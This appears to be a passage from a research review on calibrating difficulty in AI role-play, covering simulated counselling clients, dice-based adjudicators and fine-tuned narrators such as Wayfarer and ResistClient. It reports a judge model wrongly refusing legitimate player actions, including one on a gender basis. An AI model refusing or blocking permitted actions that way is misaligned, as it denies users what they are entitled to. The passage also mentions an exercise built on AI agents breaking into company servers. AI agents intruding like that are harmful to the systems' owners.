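The third row is the closest to a direct comparison between withholding information from a model and asking the model not to reveal it. Putting the whole profile in the prompt lowered the resistance score by 1.04 points, the largest drop of the three. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a model given the full profile tends to disclose it regardless of its other instructions.

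Convincing resistance seems to need both a trust gate, which withholds information, and an explicit decision to resist. A client that withholds information can still be polite and agreeable. The version that kept the trust gate but had no separate choice of reaction and behaviour also scored lower on resistance than the best earlier simulator.

A changing internal state also doesn't guarantee a realistic client. Patient-Ψ, an earlier simulator that came second on most measures, uses a detailed but static profile, yet it beat two systems that update the client's state during the conversation. In one sample session, a client from one of those systems agreed with everything the therapist reflected back, even though it was supposed to be at a stage where people don't yet see a need to change.

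Tuning such a system with an automated judge can lead a developer to remove a part that people find valuable. Human raters preferred full PatientAct to the version without a separate choice of behaviour on all five measures, but GPT-5.4, which rated the same qualities, scored the reduced version higher on all five.

### Do higher levels make outcomes proportionately harder?

With dice, a difficulty setting works if a program enforces it. Each extra point of difficulty lowers the player's chance of success by exactly five percentage points, until the chance reaches zero. No published study seems to show a similar effect for simulated characters. PatientAct's evaluation didn't vary the thresholds or the starting level of trust, so it can't show how much harder a more guarded client would be.

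*ResidencyRL* doesn't break its results down by level either. It combines all three adversarial levels, so level 3 could be much harder than level 1 or no harder at all. Before training, its doctor model produced a good diagnosis in 86.4% of ordinary cases and 81.0% of adversarial ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but the two groups contain different medical cases and the margins of error overlap.

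VeriSim provides the closest evidence. Its simulated patients can have six communication barriers, such as poor memory, limited health knowledge or emotional distress, each with a severity from 0 to 4. In the main experiment, seven models tried to diagnose 300 patients, first with every barrier at 0 and then with two barriers at levels 1 to 3. Accuracy fell by 15 to 25 percentage points, and conversations became 34% to 55% longer.

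Turning on the barriers clearly made the task harder, but Mansouri and colleagues pool levels 1 to 3 in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether level 3 is harder than level 1. They also report that a single barrier lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, while adding a third to the usual two caused only a modest further drop.

The same settings also affected weaker doctor models more, with the strongest losing 15.3 points and the weakest 24.5. If human trainees differ in the same way, a level that suits an experienced counsellor may overwhelm a novice, and a single number can't measure how hard the patient is for both.

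Many scales rely on their levels being in the right order. To obtain challenging clients from an earlier simulator, Liu and colleagues followed its design and restricted a five-point receptivity score to values from 1 to 3. This works only if lower scores produce more difficult behaviour, and research on simulated students gives some reason to doubt that they do. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reviews studies in which models imitate students of different abilities. It concludes that the results depend heavily on the model and the prompt, and that the simulated ability levels don't always match those of real students.

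Expert review can catch some of these errors. For *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), the developers wrote 128 patient scenarios, 32 for each of four difficulty tiers. Reviewers rejected one scenario and prompted the developers to move several others to a different tier. This left 29 easy, 32 medium, 36 hard and 30 "edge" cases that would challenge even experienced psychiatrists.

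In those tiers, a single difficulty label also covers both the patient's behavior and the medical complexity of the case. Easy patients cooperate, while hard ones may turn hostile under questioning, challenge the clinician's competence or demand controlled drugs. Hard cases also involve unusual symptoms, several conditions at once and drugs that interact. A clinician could fail a hard case because the diagnosis is obscure, even if the patient answers every question honestly. *ResidencyRL* avoids some of this confusion by rating medical complexity from 1 to 5, separately from the patient's level of deception.

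An operator could test a resistance scale by having the same scripted clinician question the same patient about the same secret many times at each level. If the clinician uncovers the secret in 80% of conversations at level 1, 75% at level 2 and 20% at level 3, the levels are in the right order but level 2 is barely harder than level 1. The operator could then rewrite the instructions for level 2 and test again. A second script, in which the clinician is dismissive, would show whether the patient is responding to good interviewing or giving in after a fixed number of questions.

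## Does a separate adjudicator rule more strictly?

A separate adjudicator does not necessarily rule more strictly. Tying it to written rules makes its rulings more repeatable, but no published test seems to show that separating it from the narrator makes outcomes harsher. In most split systems, a language model still chooses which actions need a check and sets their difficulty, and the narrator still sets how severe the consequences of failure are.

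A separate adjudicator may not rule more strictly. Chen and colleagues found that the models in their benchmark were lenient even though they only had to rule on actions and had no story to write.

### One action through a split system

Suppose the player types, "I grab the ladder on the moving wagon and climb up before the guard sees me." A split system might handle this in six steps:

1. A model rewrites the message as an attempt: the detective tries to grab the ladder and climb up unseen.
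2. The adjudicator decides whether the attempt needs a check. It does, because he could fall.
3. The adjudicator sets the odds. With the earlier difficulty of 9 and +2 bonus, the detective has a 70% chance and needs to roll a 7 or higher.
4. A program rolls the die and gets a 5, so the attempt fails.
5. The program updates the stored state, the record of facts that later turns rely on. It might deduct health, place the detective beside the track and mark the guard as alerted.
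6. The narrator receives the result and the new state, and writes the text that the player reads.

Only the roll in step 4 is entirely outside the models' control. Leniency can return at any step where a model makes a choice.

It can start with the player's own wording. The message above describes the climb as if it had already succeeded, and an adjudicator that reads it literally may accept that success as fact. In Intra, a text adventure that its developer, Bicking, wrote about in 2025, a model rewrites everything the player types before anything else happens. If the player writes that two characters, Marta and Ama, get into a disagreement, the game registers only that the player attempts to provoke one.

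A mistake at step 2 is a false pass, and there is no dice roll to correct it. A mistake at step 3 is harder to notice because the player sees a real roll against a target number, which may be far too low.

Even a proper die roll may not decide the outcome. Intra has a model answer a fixed list of questions about each action, including whether it is possible, whether it is trivially easy, what success and failure would look like, and how hard it is. Bicking chose this order partly so that the model would commit to a neutral view of success and failure early on. The model then receives a random roll, but it can either use the roll or decide the result "based on plot or other factors", so a model biased toward continuing the story can overrule a bad roll.

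The order of the last two steps also matters, because if a system writes its record from the narrator's text instead of from the ruling, a softened description becomes the official outcome. If the detective's leg is broken under the ruling but the narrator describes a bruise, the record will show only a bruise for the rest of the game.

Finally, the narrator can soften a failure without contradicting it. According to *Narrative & AI Authoring*, an unsigned VoyageWiki guide for people who build worlds on the game platform Voyage, the game engine determines whether an action succeeds, partly succeeds or fails, and the narrator chooses what that looks like. In a grim world, failure brings injury and loss, while in a heroic one it brings setbacks or funny mishaps. A near miss also has milder consequences than a roll that falls far short.

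None of this is lenient in itself, since a heroic world may call for mild failures. But the engine decides only that an action fails, not how badly, so the detective's 5 could mean a torn coat or a crushed foot. The guide suggests that creators set damage ranges, such as a loss of 15% to 50% of a character's health for a severe wound. A program could go further and deduct the health before the narrator writes anything.

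### What four game masters tested

Developers have split the work in different ways. In *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth*, Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2024) gave GPT-4 programs to call while it ran a tabletop game based on the film *Labyrinth*. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a game called ChatRPG. In CriticaLLM, the automated game master by Berlaimont and colleagues, a judge model screens the player's actions. Voyage runs on what its developer, Latitude, calls a World Engine.

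| Game master | What a model decides | What code decides | What the evaluation compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | When to roll and how hard the action is | The roll and whether it succeeds | Six versions of the game master |
| ChatRPG, second version | Each side's chance of hitting and the severity of the damage | Who hits and how much health they lose | The second version with the first |
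| CriticaLLM | Whether an action is allowed at all | The die roll in combat | Four models, on story variety and resistance to manipulation; nine players also rated the game |
| World Engine | Apparently, how hard an action is | The result and the state of the world, according to Latitude | No published test |

The Labyrinth study is now mainly of historical interest, but it is the only one of the four that added and removed the parts separately. Its game master used function calling, which lets the model pause its reply, call a program, for example to roll a die or remove an item from a player's bag, and continue with the result. GPT-4 played the game master and four players in 24 scenes, once with each version. Seven people rated the game master's replies from 1 to 5. Consistency meant fitting the story and game state so far, while reliability included following the rules and turning down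 invalid moves.

| Version | Consistency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Dice and state functions | 4.39 | 3.95 |
| Dice function only | 3.98 | 3.65 |
| State functions only | 3.36 | 3.27 |
| Stored state that GPT-4 rewrites itself | 3.70 | 3.63 |
| Stored state that never changes | 3.42 | 3.36 |
| No functions or stored state | 3.69 | 3.86 |

Reliability is the closest of these measures to strictness, and the full system scored only slightly higher on it than the version with no functions, a difference well within chance. The functions mainly helped the game proceed. Without a dice function, the game master often asked for a roll that nobody could produce, and the game stalled.

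Some of the plain version's apparent strictness was also mistaken. In one scene it told a knight he had no enchanted quill to lend to a friend, when he did have one. The evaluator still gave the reply full marks for reliability, which suggests that ratings like these partly measure whether a game master sounds firm.

With only the dice function, the game master let players do unrealistic things too easily, according to one evaluator. In Song and colleagues' example, a player tries to talk a troll out of a golden key that the troll is using as a toothpick, and a second player offers to help by listening to the troll's tooth-picking habits. One of the players had announced a difficulty of 5 on a six-sided die, but the game master called for a roll against 3, apparently because help from teammates lowers the difficulty in this game. The program rolled fairly, but the lower difficulty that the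 model gave it doubled the chance of success from 33% to 67%. The roll was a 5, so the attempt would have succeeded anyway, but the evaluator found the help ridiculous and gave the reply the lowest score.

Song and colleagues also ran 30 short tests of whether the game master recorded changes correctly, such as a new object in the scene. The version with only state functions produced the right record 46% of the time, compared with 42% for the full system and 27% when GPT-4 rewrote the record itself. Newer models should do much better, but any model can still use its functions incorrectly, and a consequence that never enters the record can't affect the next scene.

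ChatRPG offers better evidence that players notice a stricter game master. The first version sent one long prompt, with the whole conversation, to a model that wrote the outcome directly. The second version had a narrator that could call programs to wound a character, heal a character or resolve a fight, and an "archivist" model that maintained the record. Twelve people played both. Many described the first version as overly permissive, and one said it felt as if they were guiding the game master instead of the other way round. Overall, they favored the second version on every question about preference.

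In one example from the second version, the player swings a sword at a guard's arm to disarm him. The narrator chooses a medium chance of hitting and a high severity, and the program returns a hit for 12 of the guard's 40 health points. The narrator then writes that the guard winces but holds on to his sword. The program's result didn't cover whether the guard was disarmed, so the narrator decided that itself, and decided against the player.

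The first version was sometimes too harsh as well. In fights, characters stumbled or injured themselves when the system couldn't identify their target, and one player complained of tripping while trying to kick a ball. Players may therefore have liked the second version because its outcomes made sense, not because more of them were bad. Jørgensen and colleagues did not count failures in either version. They also changed several things at once, including the model's reasoning, the worked examples in its instructions and its memory, so the study can't isolate the effect of the split.

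ChatRPG could still be too lenient for two reasons. First, the archivist updates the record after reading the narrator's text, which is the risky order described above. Second, the model provider's content filter interrupted some fights because the descriptions were too violent. If the filter blocks the description of a severe injury, the player may never see a consequence that the program has already imposed.

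The judge model in CriticaLLM has a narrower task. It reads the player's message along with the state of the room and the game, and either passes the action on or rejects it with an explanation. In combat, a 20-sided die then determines whether the action works. Screening can block impossible actions, but it does not affect how often possible actions succeed or what follows from them. Six of the nine players said their choices had little or no impact on the game. Berlaimont and colleagues attribute this partly to the short history they give the model and partly to their effort to protect the original plot.

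The judge also blocked actions that should have been allowed. It refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts aren't physical, which is a strange rule for a fantasy game. It also stopped a female character from exploring alone because she was a girl, but let a male character do the same. These rejections make a game stricter without making it more realistic. Six players found the screening useful for immersion, though six also leaned towards saying it was easy to get around. Nobody played a version without the judge, so the study can't show how much difference it made.

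Latitude, which also makes the older text adventure AI Dungeon, makes the boldest claims. In April 2026, Latitude's *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming* called the World Engine a "deterministic system" that enforces the rules as an "impartial Game Master". It is supposed to track health, belongings, money and relationships over thousands of turns. When Voyage opened to everyone in August, chief executive Nick Walton said in the announcement that players had wanted a game that could challenge them and that a single model couldn't deliver it (Latitude, 2026). Latitude is describing its own product, and it doesn't seem to have published a test of these claims.

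A deterministic system always gives the same result for the same inputs, so its strictness depends on those inputs. According to VoyageWiki's *V33 reference*, creators describe their difficulty scale in ordinary language, in instructions for one of the platform's AI tasks. Its sample scale defines a hard action as one where "specialists may fail" and an impossible one as beyond any mundane attempt. If the guide is right, a model has to classify the detective's leap using these descriptions. It could label the leap "hard" when it should be "impossible", and the engine would then apply the wrong odds.

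### Replaying 378 actions on the same dice

None of these evaluations changed the adjudicator while keeping the action and the die roll fixed. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) did, using methods from military wargames. Umpires of these games have argued for two centuries about how much freedom they should have. In the 1820s, they settled moves with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many had switched to their own judgement because the rules were too slow.

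The actions came from an exercise about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face. The players' roles included investigators and regulators, but no people took part, and fixed scripts supplied every move. For every action, the script gave the player's estimate of the odds and a list of points for and against it. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games and had different adjudicators set the difficulty again, while each action kept its original roll of a 20-sided die. He compared four methods:

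- **Rigid:** the rulebook turns the player's stated odds into a difficulty and adds a modifier, mostly for the number of points in favour minus the number against. No model is involved.
- **Semi-Rigid:** a judge model starts from the rulebook's numbers and may adjust them within limits if it gives a reason.
- **Free:** a judge model sets the difficulty itself and treats the player's odds as just another claim.
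- **Panel:** four models from different developers each rule as in the Free method, and the median of their odds counts.

In one case, a player gives an action a 60% chance of success, and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets the difficulty at 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. Under the Free method, Gemini 3.1 Pro sets the difficulty at 12 and adds nothing, so the action fails on the same roll.

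The rulebook's numbers happen to match the detective's grab at the ladder, with a 70% chance of success. Gemini's ruling gives only 45%. Any roll from 7 to 11 would succeed under the rulebook and fail under Gemini, so the two rulings disagree on a quarter of all possible rolls. Here the model was stricter than both the rulebook and the player, but over all 378 actions there was no such pattern:

| Adjudicator | Average chance of success | Actions that succeeded | Outcomes changed from the rulebook |
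|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid (rulebook) | 74.3% | 271 | – |
| Semi-Rigid, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 279 | 18 |
| Semi-Rigid, Opus 5 | 71.4% | 265 | 20 |
| Semi-Rigid, Opus 5 in an agent session | 69.1% | 258 | 19 |
| Free, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.2% | 251 | 44 |
| Free, Opus 5 | 77.0% | 287 | 38 |
| Free, Opus 5 in an agent session | 74.5% | 280 | 47 |
| Panel of four models | 75.4% | 279 | 40 |

The agent session is the same model running inside software that adds its own instructions and tools. Three of the six single judges let fewer actions succeed than the rulebook did, and the other three let more. More freedom made Gemini stricter and Opus more lenient, so an operator can't assume either method will produce a harsher game. The choice of method explained 0.2% of the variation in the odds.

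Every adjudicator was also more generous than the scripted players, whose stated odds averaged 58.5%, enough for about 221 actions to succeed with average dice rolls. Even the rulebook was more generous, and a wish to please the player can't explain this because it only applies a formula. The formula starts from the player's own estimate, so the extra 16 percentage points must come from the modifiers. Each modifier is worth five percentage points, so the average net bonus was about three modifiers. The scripts presumably listed more points in favour of the actions than against them.

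The panel let only eight more actions succeed than the rulebook did, but it changed 40 outcomes: 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. An operator who checked only the overall success rate would conclude that the two were nearly identical, but individual outcomes, such as whether the detective survives a particular jump, matter a great deal to players.

### How often a judge disagrees with itself

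The clearest difference between the methods was in how repeatable they were. Epstein ran two of the judges again on the same actions and dice, and counted how many outcomes changed:

| Judge | Semi-Rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in an agent session | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Opus changed about 11 of 378 outcomes when it started from the rulebook and about 60 when it didn't. The rulebook alone would change none, since it always gives the same answer. Both judges saw the same information under both methods, so the difference comes from whether the rulebook sets the initial number.

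Starting from the rulebook's difficulty seems to make a judge more consistent, even when the judge usually changes it. Under the Semi-Rigid method, Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty 93% of the time and Opus only 16%, yet Opus was the more consistent of the two.

Changing the judge model made little difference. Under the Free method, Opus and Gemini disagreed on 17.5% of outcomes, but two runs of the same judge would disagree on about 14.7%. The gap of roughly three points was similar under the Semi-Rigid method, and nine games are too few to be sure that it is real. An operator who wants predictable rulings would therefore probably gain more from writing a table of difficulties than from looking for a better judge.

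Repeatable rulings are useful in role-play because many chat programs let users regenerate a reply. If a judge sets new odds each time, a failed jump may succeed on the second try even with the same die roll. Storing the ruling along with the roll would prevent this.

Epstein didn't run the panel twice, so it is unclear whether four models are steadier than one. Removing one member changed 3.8% of outcomes on average, so no single model dominated. But the panel was poor at flagging doubtful cases. Its rulings differed from the rulebook about as often when its members nearly agreed as when they were far apart, and no model used the "not sure" option in 1,511 rulings.

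Anyone who builds a panel should compare the members' odds of success rather than their difficulties, because members may also set different modifiers. For one action, four judges set difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12 and modifiers of 3, 3, 9 and 6, so the chances of success were 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%. The second and third judges gave the same odds, although their difficulties differed by 6.

A few unstable rulings can change a whole story. In one of the exercise's storylines, a new generation of AI agents takes up the work of the old one. This happened in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. It depended on the success of a single action, which came up only 15 times in the nine games, and the number of games in which it happened changed whenever Epstein reran a judge. Another storyline depended on 190 rulings and ended the same way in all nine games under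 every adjudicator, except in one game when Gemini ruled a second time. A death or an arrest in a detective story is more like the first storyline, since it often depends on one roll.

### What would make the rulings harsher

Epstein's study measures how much rulings change but can't show which are right. No human umpire has ruled on the same actions, so odds of 74% may be too high, or the scripted estimates may have been too low. Epstein plans to have two wargamers judge 40 of the actions without seeing the models' rulings. All nine games also come from a single scripted exercise and share much of their text. Epstein founded the consultancy that runs the exercise, and the firm could profit if these methods became popular.

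The study also skips two steps where role-play models go wrong. It gave every action a roll, so a false pass was impossible, and no narrator had to describe the failures. All the judges were separate from any narrator, so the results show what rules add to a separate adjudicator, but the study doesn't compare a separate adjudicator with a single model that both narrates and adjudicates.

Still, an operator who wants harsher outcomes may do better to change the rulebook than the judge. Without its modifiers, Epstein's rulebook would have matched the players' average of about 58%, a larger drop than any judge produced. The rulebook could also set outcomes regardless of what the player claims. Epstein adapted the US Naval War College's rigid method, in which results come from tables and data fixed in advance.

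For the railway yard, the operator could write such a table before the game, with a difficulty of 9 for grabbing a ladder on a moving wagon and no chance of jumping over a train. A program would apply it the same way every time. But the player won't use the table's exact words, so a model still has to match each message to a row. If the model matches "I vault up and over the wagon" to the ladder row, the detective gets a 60% chance at something that should be impossible.

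## Does fine-tuning on failure and resistance work?

Fine-tuning can teach a model when to resist as well as how. In the best study so far, a small fine-tuned model playing counselling clients judged when to resist better than GPT-5.1 did with a detailed prompt. In games, fine-tuning has produced narrators that readily injure and kill the player's character, and many players enjoy them. But nobody seems to have measured whether these narrators make players fail at the right rate, and the makers of the best-known one describe its world as too pessimistic.

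### What the examples have to contain

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce its examples, including how often attempts fail in them. Suppose a share *q* of the examples of some action end in failure, and the model expects failure with probability *p*. Training tries to minimise the average loss,

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. So a model that learns its examples perfectly will make the player fail exactly as often as they do.

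If the detective should catch the wagon's ladder 60% of the time, 1,000 examples of that attempt should include about 600 successes. A developer who keeps only the 400 failures to make the game harsher teaches the model that the attempt always fails. Keeping the successes but including every failure twice is a milder version of the same mistake, because it lowers the success rate in the examples to 43%.

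The examples also need to show sensible attempts failing. If only reckless characters get hurt, the model may learn that any reasonable-sounding plan works. A developer could avoid this by rolling dice to decide each outcome, then having a model write the scene to match.

Even training data with the right overall failure rate isn't enough, because the model could learn the average and apply it to every action. The data also needs examples that differ in a detail that affects the outcome, such as a detective who catches the ladder of a slow wagon but misses the ladder of a fast one. It should include many routine actions that succeed, such as walking along the platform, so the model can learn to treat them as safe.

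Training examples need to give characters a reason to refuse. If a guard turns down every request, the model learns that guards refuse. It can learn what persuades him if he turns down a bribe because he nearly lost his job over one last year, but opens the gate for a detective with a warrant. Refusals should also vary in form, as they do in the simulator by Sabour and colleagues.

Finally, the training data needs some examples in which the character gives in because the user earned it. Without them, the model may learn that characters never stop resisting, or that they stop after a few turns whatever the user does.

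In other kinds of judgement, correcting a model's optimism can easily make it too pessimistic. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had models judge research proposals that experts had also rated. The models were too optimistic, so the researchers tried a more aggressive prompt. One model then caught 98.7% of the weak proposals but recognised only 3.4% of the sound ones. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet's forecasts were nearly accurate for bad outcomes but 6.6 points too low for good ones. A narrator with that bias would judge the danger of the train correctly but underrate a good plan for boarding it. Neither result comes from fine-tuning on stories, so both are only analogies.

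### How Latitude trained Wayfarer

AI Dungeon players often complained that models never let them fail or die. In January 2025, Latitude responded with Wayfarer, a narrator with 12 billion weights. It describes the training in the model card, or public documentation, for AI Dungeon's *Wayfarer-12B*:

1. Latitude started from the base version of Mistral Nemo, which had only been through pre-training.
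2. It fine-tuned this model on 180,000 examples of instructions and replies in a chat format.
3. It generated text adventures by having two language models play scenarios from AI Dungeon, one as the narrator and one as the player.
4. Five types of player went through each scenario, each with a different starting situation, such as another location or faction.
5. A run ended when the main character died or the text reached 8,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. That is roughly 6,000 English words.
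6. Latitude fine-tuned the model again on an even mix of these adventures and role-play.

Neither the narrator nor the player could see the other's underlying logic, so the player could surprise the narrator. This precaution is sensible because a single model writing both sides might have the player try only things that suit the plot, leaving out the awkward things that real players try. The five player types should help for the same reason, although Latitude doesn't name them.

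Latitude blames preference training for making models too nice. Starting from a base model avoids that training, but some of the niceness may come from earlier training, as with sycophancy. In *SoundnessBench*, the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model were almost equally optimistic under an ordinary prompt.

More importantly, the card mentions no dice, odds or rules, so the narrator model seems to have determined how often players failed, and Wayfarer learned that rate. Latitude said it wanted pessimism, with frequent failure and no "plot armor" (the protection main characters get because the story needs them), to offset the positivity of ordinary models. But even if the two biases cancel out on average, easy actions like climbing a ladder can still fail too often and hard ones like a long leap can still succeed too often.

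A sample exchange on the card, partly a joke, shows uncalibrated harshness. The player peers into the darkness, and a grue, a monster from the old text adventure *Zork*, eats them, ending the game. The exchange omits the warning about grues that *Zork* gives players first.

Latitude also says it trained Wayfarer only on single-turn data, which normally means each example has one user message and one reply. If so, the model had little practice at carrying an injury from one turn to the next, even though the simulated games ran for pages.

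### From Wayfarer to Equinox

Latitude trained its later models differently, in ways that partly address these problems. For AI Dungeon's *Wayfarer 2 12B*, it slowed the pace and added role-play transcripts with a balance of positive and negative sentiment. It also made death possible for every character, not just the player's. This is more even-handed but not necessarily harsher on the player, whose opponents can now die too.

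The training data for AI Dungeon's *Harbinger 24B* included multi-turn adventures. Latitude then applied preference optimization on user preference data, and describes the result as more coherent but still unforgiving. This step could have restored leniency if the users preferred to succeed, though players who seek out harsh games may well prefer the opposite. Latitude doesn't report failure rates from before and after this step, so its effect on leniency is unknown.

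AI Dungeon's *Equinox 31B* is the most deliberate attempt at balance. Latitude trained it on both the Wayfarer 2 data and the data used for *Hearthfire 24B*, a model for quiet, everyday scenes that Latitude describes as cooperative rather than punishing.

A mix of grues and squirrels balances the tone, but the consequences are calibrated only if something in the scene determines which one the player meets. A model trained on this mix might learn that people get hurt in dungeons and stay safe in coffee shops, whatever they attempt. Many players may be happy with that. Latitude directs players who want the grimmest stories back to Harbinger or Wayfarer 2.

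None of these model cards includes an evaluation, but there are signs that the training overshot. *AI Models and their Differences*, AI Dungeon's help page for players, describes Wayfarer Small 2 (the in-game name for Wayfarer 2 12B) as tuned for an "overly pessimistic world" where people are mostly unkind and the environment "loves to inflict pain on you".

AI Dungeon also advises players who want a gentler model to add terms such as "slice of life" or "nonviolent" to their instructions and remove any mention of a "dungeon master", which prompts the model to introduce problems. It warns that even this may fail, because it trained the model exclusively to be challenging. It gives the same advice and warning for the larger Wayfarer model, which has 70 billion weights.

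Some of what those players want to switch off is misfortune unrelated to their choices. If bandits attack the detective while he waits on an empty platform, the game is more dangerous, but nothing he did caused the attack and his choices matter no more than before. Prompts can have the same flaw. The help page suggests the instruction "bad things will happen to all characters" for players who find another model, Hermes 3 405B, too agreeable. But a player can delete a line from a prompt, whereas fine-tuned behavior may persist even after the player tells the model to stop.

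### Clients who resist for a reason

The data in the counselling study by Liu and colleagues is much closer to the kind needed for calibration. They started with a large collection of real counselling conversations in Chinese and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to add resistance. Such collections contain little of it, partly because publishers remove difficult material to protect privacy.

The model first summarised each client's background: the current problem, long-standing vulnerabilities, recent triggers, whatever keeps the problem going, and sources of support. It then looked for places where the counsellor's words might touch a sore point. At such a place, it rewrote the client's reply and up to three later turns, leaving the rest of the session alone. The resistance could take five forms:

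- Controlling clients dominate the conversation or reject its direction.
- Emotional clients express anger, despair or distress.
- Defensive clients question the counsellor's competence or methods.
- Avoidant clients change the subject or bury the question in detail.
- Compliant clients seem to cooperate but give vague answers that lead nowhere.

Two further labels covered cooperation, one for clients who go along and one for clients who actively explore the problem. Every client reply received a label and a short reason. In one example, the counsellor asks what made the client feel distant from her mother. The client objects that the question is too direct, and the reason given is that it may bring up painful childhood memories. If a client stopped resisting, the reason had to explain how the counsellor's last message had helped, so the model gets examples of cooperation that the user has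 earned.

In early versions of the data, DeepSeek often mistook ordinary agreement for compliant resistance, so Liu and colleagues tightened the definition and added counterexamples in which the client was not resisting. Agreement between the model and four professional counsellors then rose from 0.58 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The background summaries remained less reliable. The counsellors judged 82% of a sample of 200 to be both complete and faithful, up from 53% at first.

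### Training on the reasons

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, with the loss

*L* = −Σ log *P*(type, reply, reason | background, conversation so far, counsellor's message)

where the sum runs over all the client's turns. The model is therefore penalised for choosing the wrong kind of reaction or giving the wrong reason, as well as for writing the wrong words. It also learns from cooperative replies, so constant refusal would raise the loss.

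The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of example answers. The fine-tuned model played 300 clients in conversations with a counselling model, SoulChat2.0, and wrote three candidate replies at each turn. Before each reply, it had to reason in three steps about the client's background, the client's current state and the reaction that should follow. The four counsellors scored each step from 0 to 5. They also scored the reply and how well it matched the chosen reaction.

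Liu and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1 and counted the match between the decision and the reply towards the scores of both. Suppose a candidate scores 4 on everything else, which becomes 0.6. If it decides on defensive resistance but writes a friendly reply, it might score 1 for the match, which becomes −0.6. The decision and the reply then total 0 each, compared with 1.6 each for a perfect match.

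The training method subtracts the mean of the three candidates' rewards from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Each word in the reasoning then gets credit for its own step and all later ones, so a convincing reply also adds to the credit of the reasoning that led to it. The method makes words with positive credit more likely and words with negative credit less likely, but limits how much the model can change.

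The counsellors scored whether a reaction was plausible, not how difficult the client was. Rewarding difficulty alone would have pushed the model towards refusing everything.

### Results against prompted models

To test ResistClient, their finished model, Liu and colleagues replayed 100 conversations with the counsellor's lines fixed and had different models write the client's replies. The prompted models had a fair chance because their prompt included definitions of all seven reactions, expert examples, and instructions to follow the same reasoning steps and neither comply constantly nor resist deliberately.

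The paper reports how often each model resisted, what share of that resistance came at the right moment, and at what share of the right moments the model resisted. Together, these figures imply that the client should have resisted in about 34 of every 100 replies. The table converts the results to counts per 100 replies.

| Model | Resisted | Right moment | Wrong moment | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
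| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 45 | 16 | 29 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 37 | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 36 | 21 | 15 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B after supervised fine-tuning | 39 | 25 | 14 | 9 |
| ResistClient, after both stages | 38 | 27 | 11 | 7 |

The prompted version of Qwen3-8B resisted more often than the fine-tuned one, but its timing was little better than chance. It was right 37% of the time, compared with 34% for a client that resisted at random. Fine-tuning reduced both misplaced and missed resistance, which making the model harsher overall couldn't do. Supervised fine-tuning brought most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added the rest.

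These results complicate Liu and colleagues' own argument that prompted models are too compliant. GPT-5.1 resisted in 36% of replies, slightly closer to the correct overall rate than ResistClient's 38%. A comparison of overall rates alone would therefore favor GPT-5.1, even though ResistClient is the better model.

The counsellors also rated how well the resistance suited the moment, on a scale from 0 to 2. ResistClient scored 1.58, GPT-5.1 scored 1.35 and the prompted Qwen3-8B scored 1.04.

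But the test favours ResistClient in two ways. The 100 conversations came from the same dataset as the training examples, so the model may already have seen some of them, and it had certainly learned the dataset's standard for when to resist. The four counsellors who rated the results had also checked the labels and supplied the training scores, so the model had learned to satisfy these judges. Some of its lead over GPT-5.1 may come from these advantages.

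A second test used 50 full sessions, with SoulChat2.0 as the counsellor and every simulator running on the same underlying model. The rival simulators relied on prompting:

| Simulator | Cooperative replies | Turns per session | Realism (0–3) | Fit with profile (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-Ψ | 87.9% | 11.2 | 1.87 | 1.32 |
| Random emotion added each turn | 78.6% | 12.7 | 1.95 | 1.60 |
| Low receptivity score | 62.3% | 16.7 | 2.01 | 1.83 |
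| ResistClient | 60.8% | 17.9 | 2.39 | 1.75 |

Clients given a low receptivity score were almost as uncooperative as fine-tuned clients and kept to their profiles slightly better, but the fine-tuned clients were more realistic. Liu and colleagues found the low-receptivity clients repetitive, much like the patient stuck in a loop of polite refusal. So an operator who only wants a more difficult client can probably get one from a prompt.

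ResistClient also seems to react to what the counsellor does. In one session, it plays an exhausted woman who grew up believing she had to be strong. She talks openly at first, but when the counsellor suggests asking for help, she says he may not understand her situation. He tries to persuade her that accepting support is a kind of strength, which upsets her more. When he acknowledges how much she is coping with, she opens up again.

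ResistClient resisted in 38% to 52% of its replies, depending on which of eight counselling models it was talking to. This is encouraging, because a client with a fixed habit of refusing would resist all eight models about equally. But it doesn't show that real clients would have resisted the same counsellors.

The clients' style of resistance also reflects where the data came from. Liu and colleagues counted 1,277 cases of compliant resistance and only 116 of controlling resistance, and they link the difference to the value Chinese culture places on harmony. A model trained on these sessions would have few examples to learn from for playing a guard who shouts.

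### What a test of calibrated harshness would need

Wayfarer and ResistClient have opposite gaps in their evidence. Real players use Wayfarer, which had 15,904 downloads in one month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. AI Dungeon reports that many paying subscribers choose the second version even though it is free. This is good evidence that people want stakes, but these players chose a model that Latitude advertises as brutal, and they may enjoy one that is too harsh, so we can't conclude from their enthusiasm that Wayfarer is calibrated.

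Liu and colleagues measured timing directly, but no trainee practised with ResistClient in their study. They judged timing against real sessions that a model had rewritten, with counsellors checking samples. Nobody has shown that real clients resist in a third of their replies.

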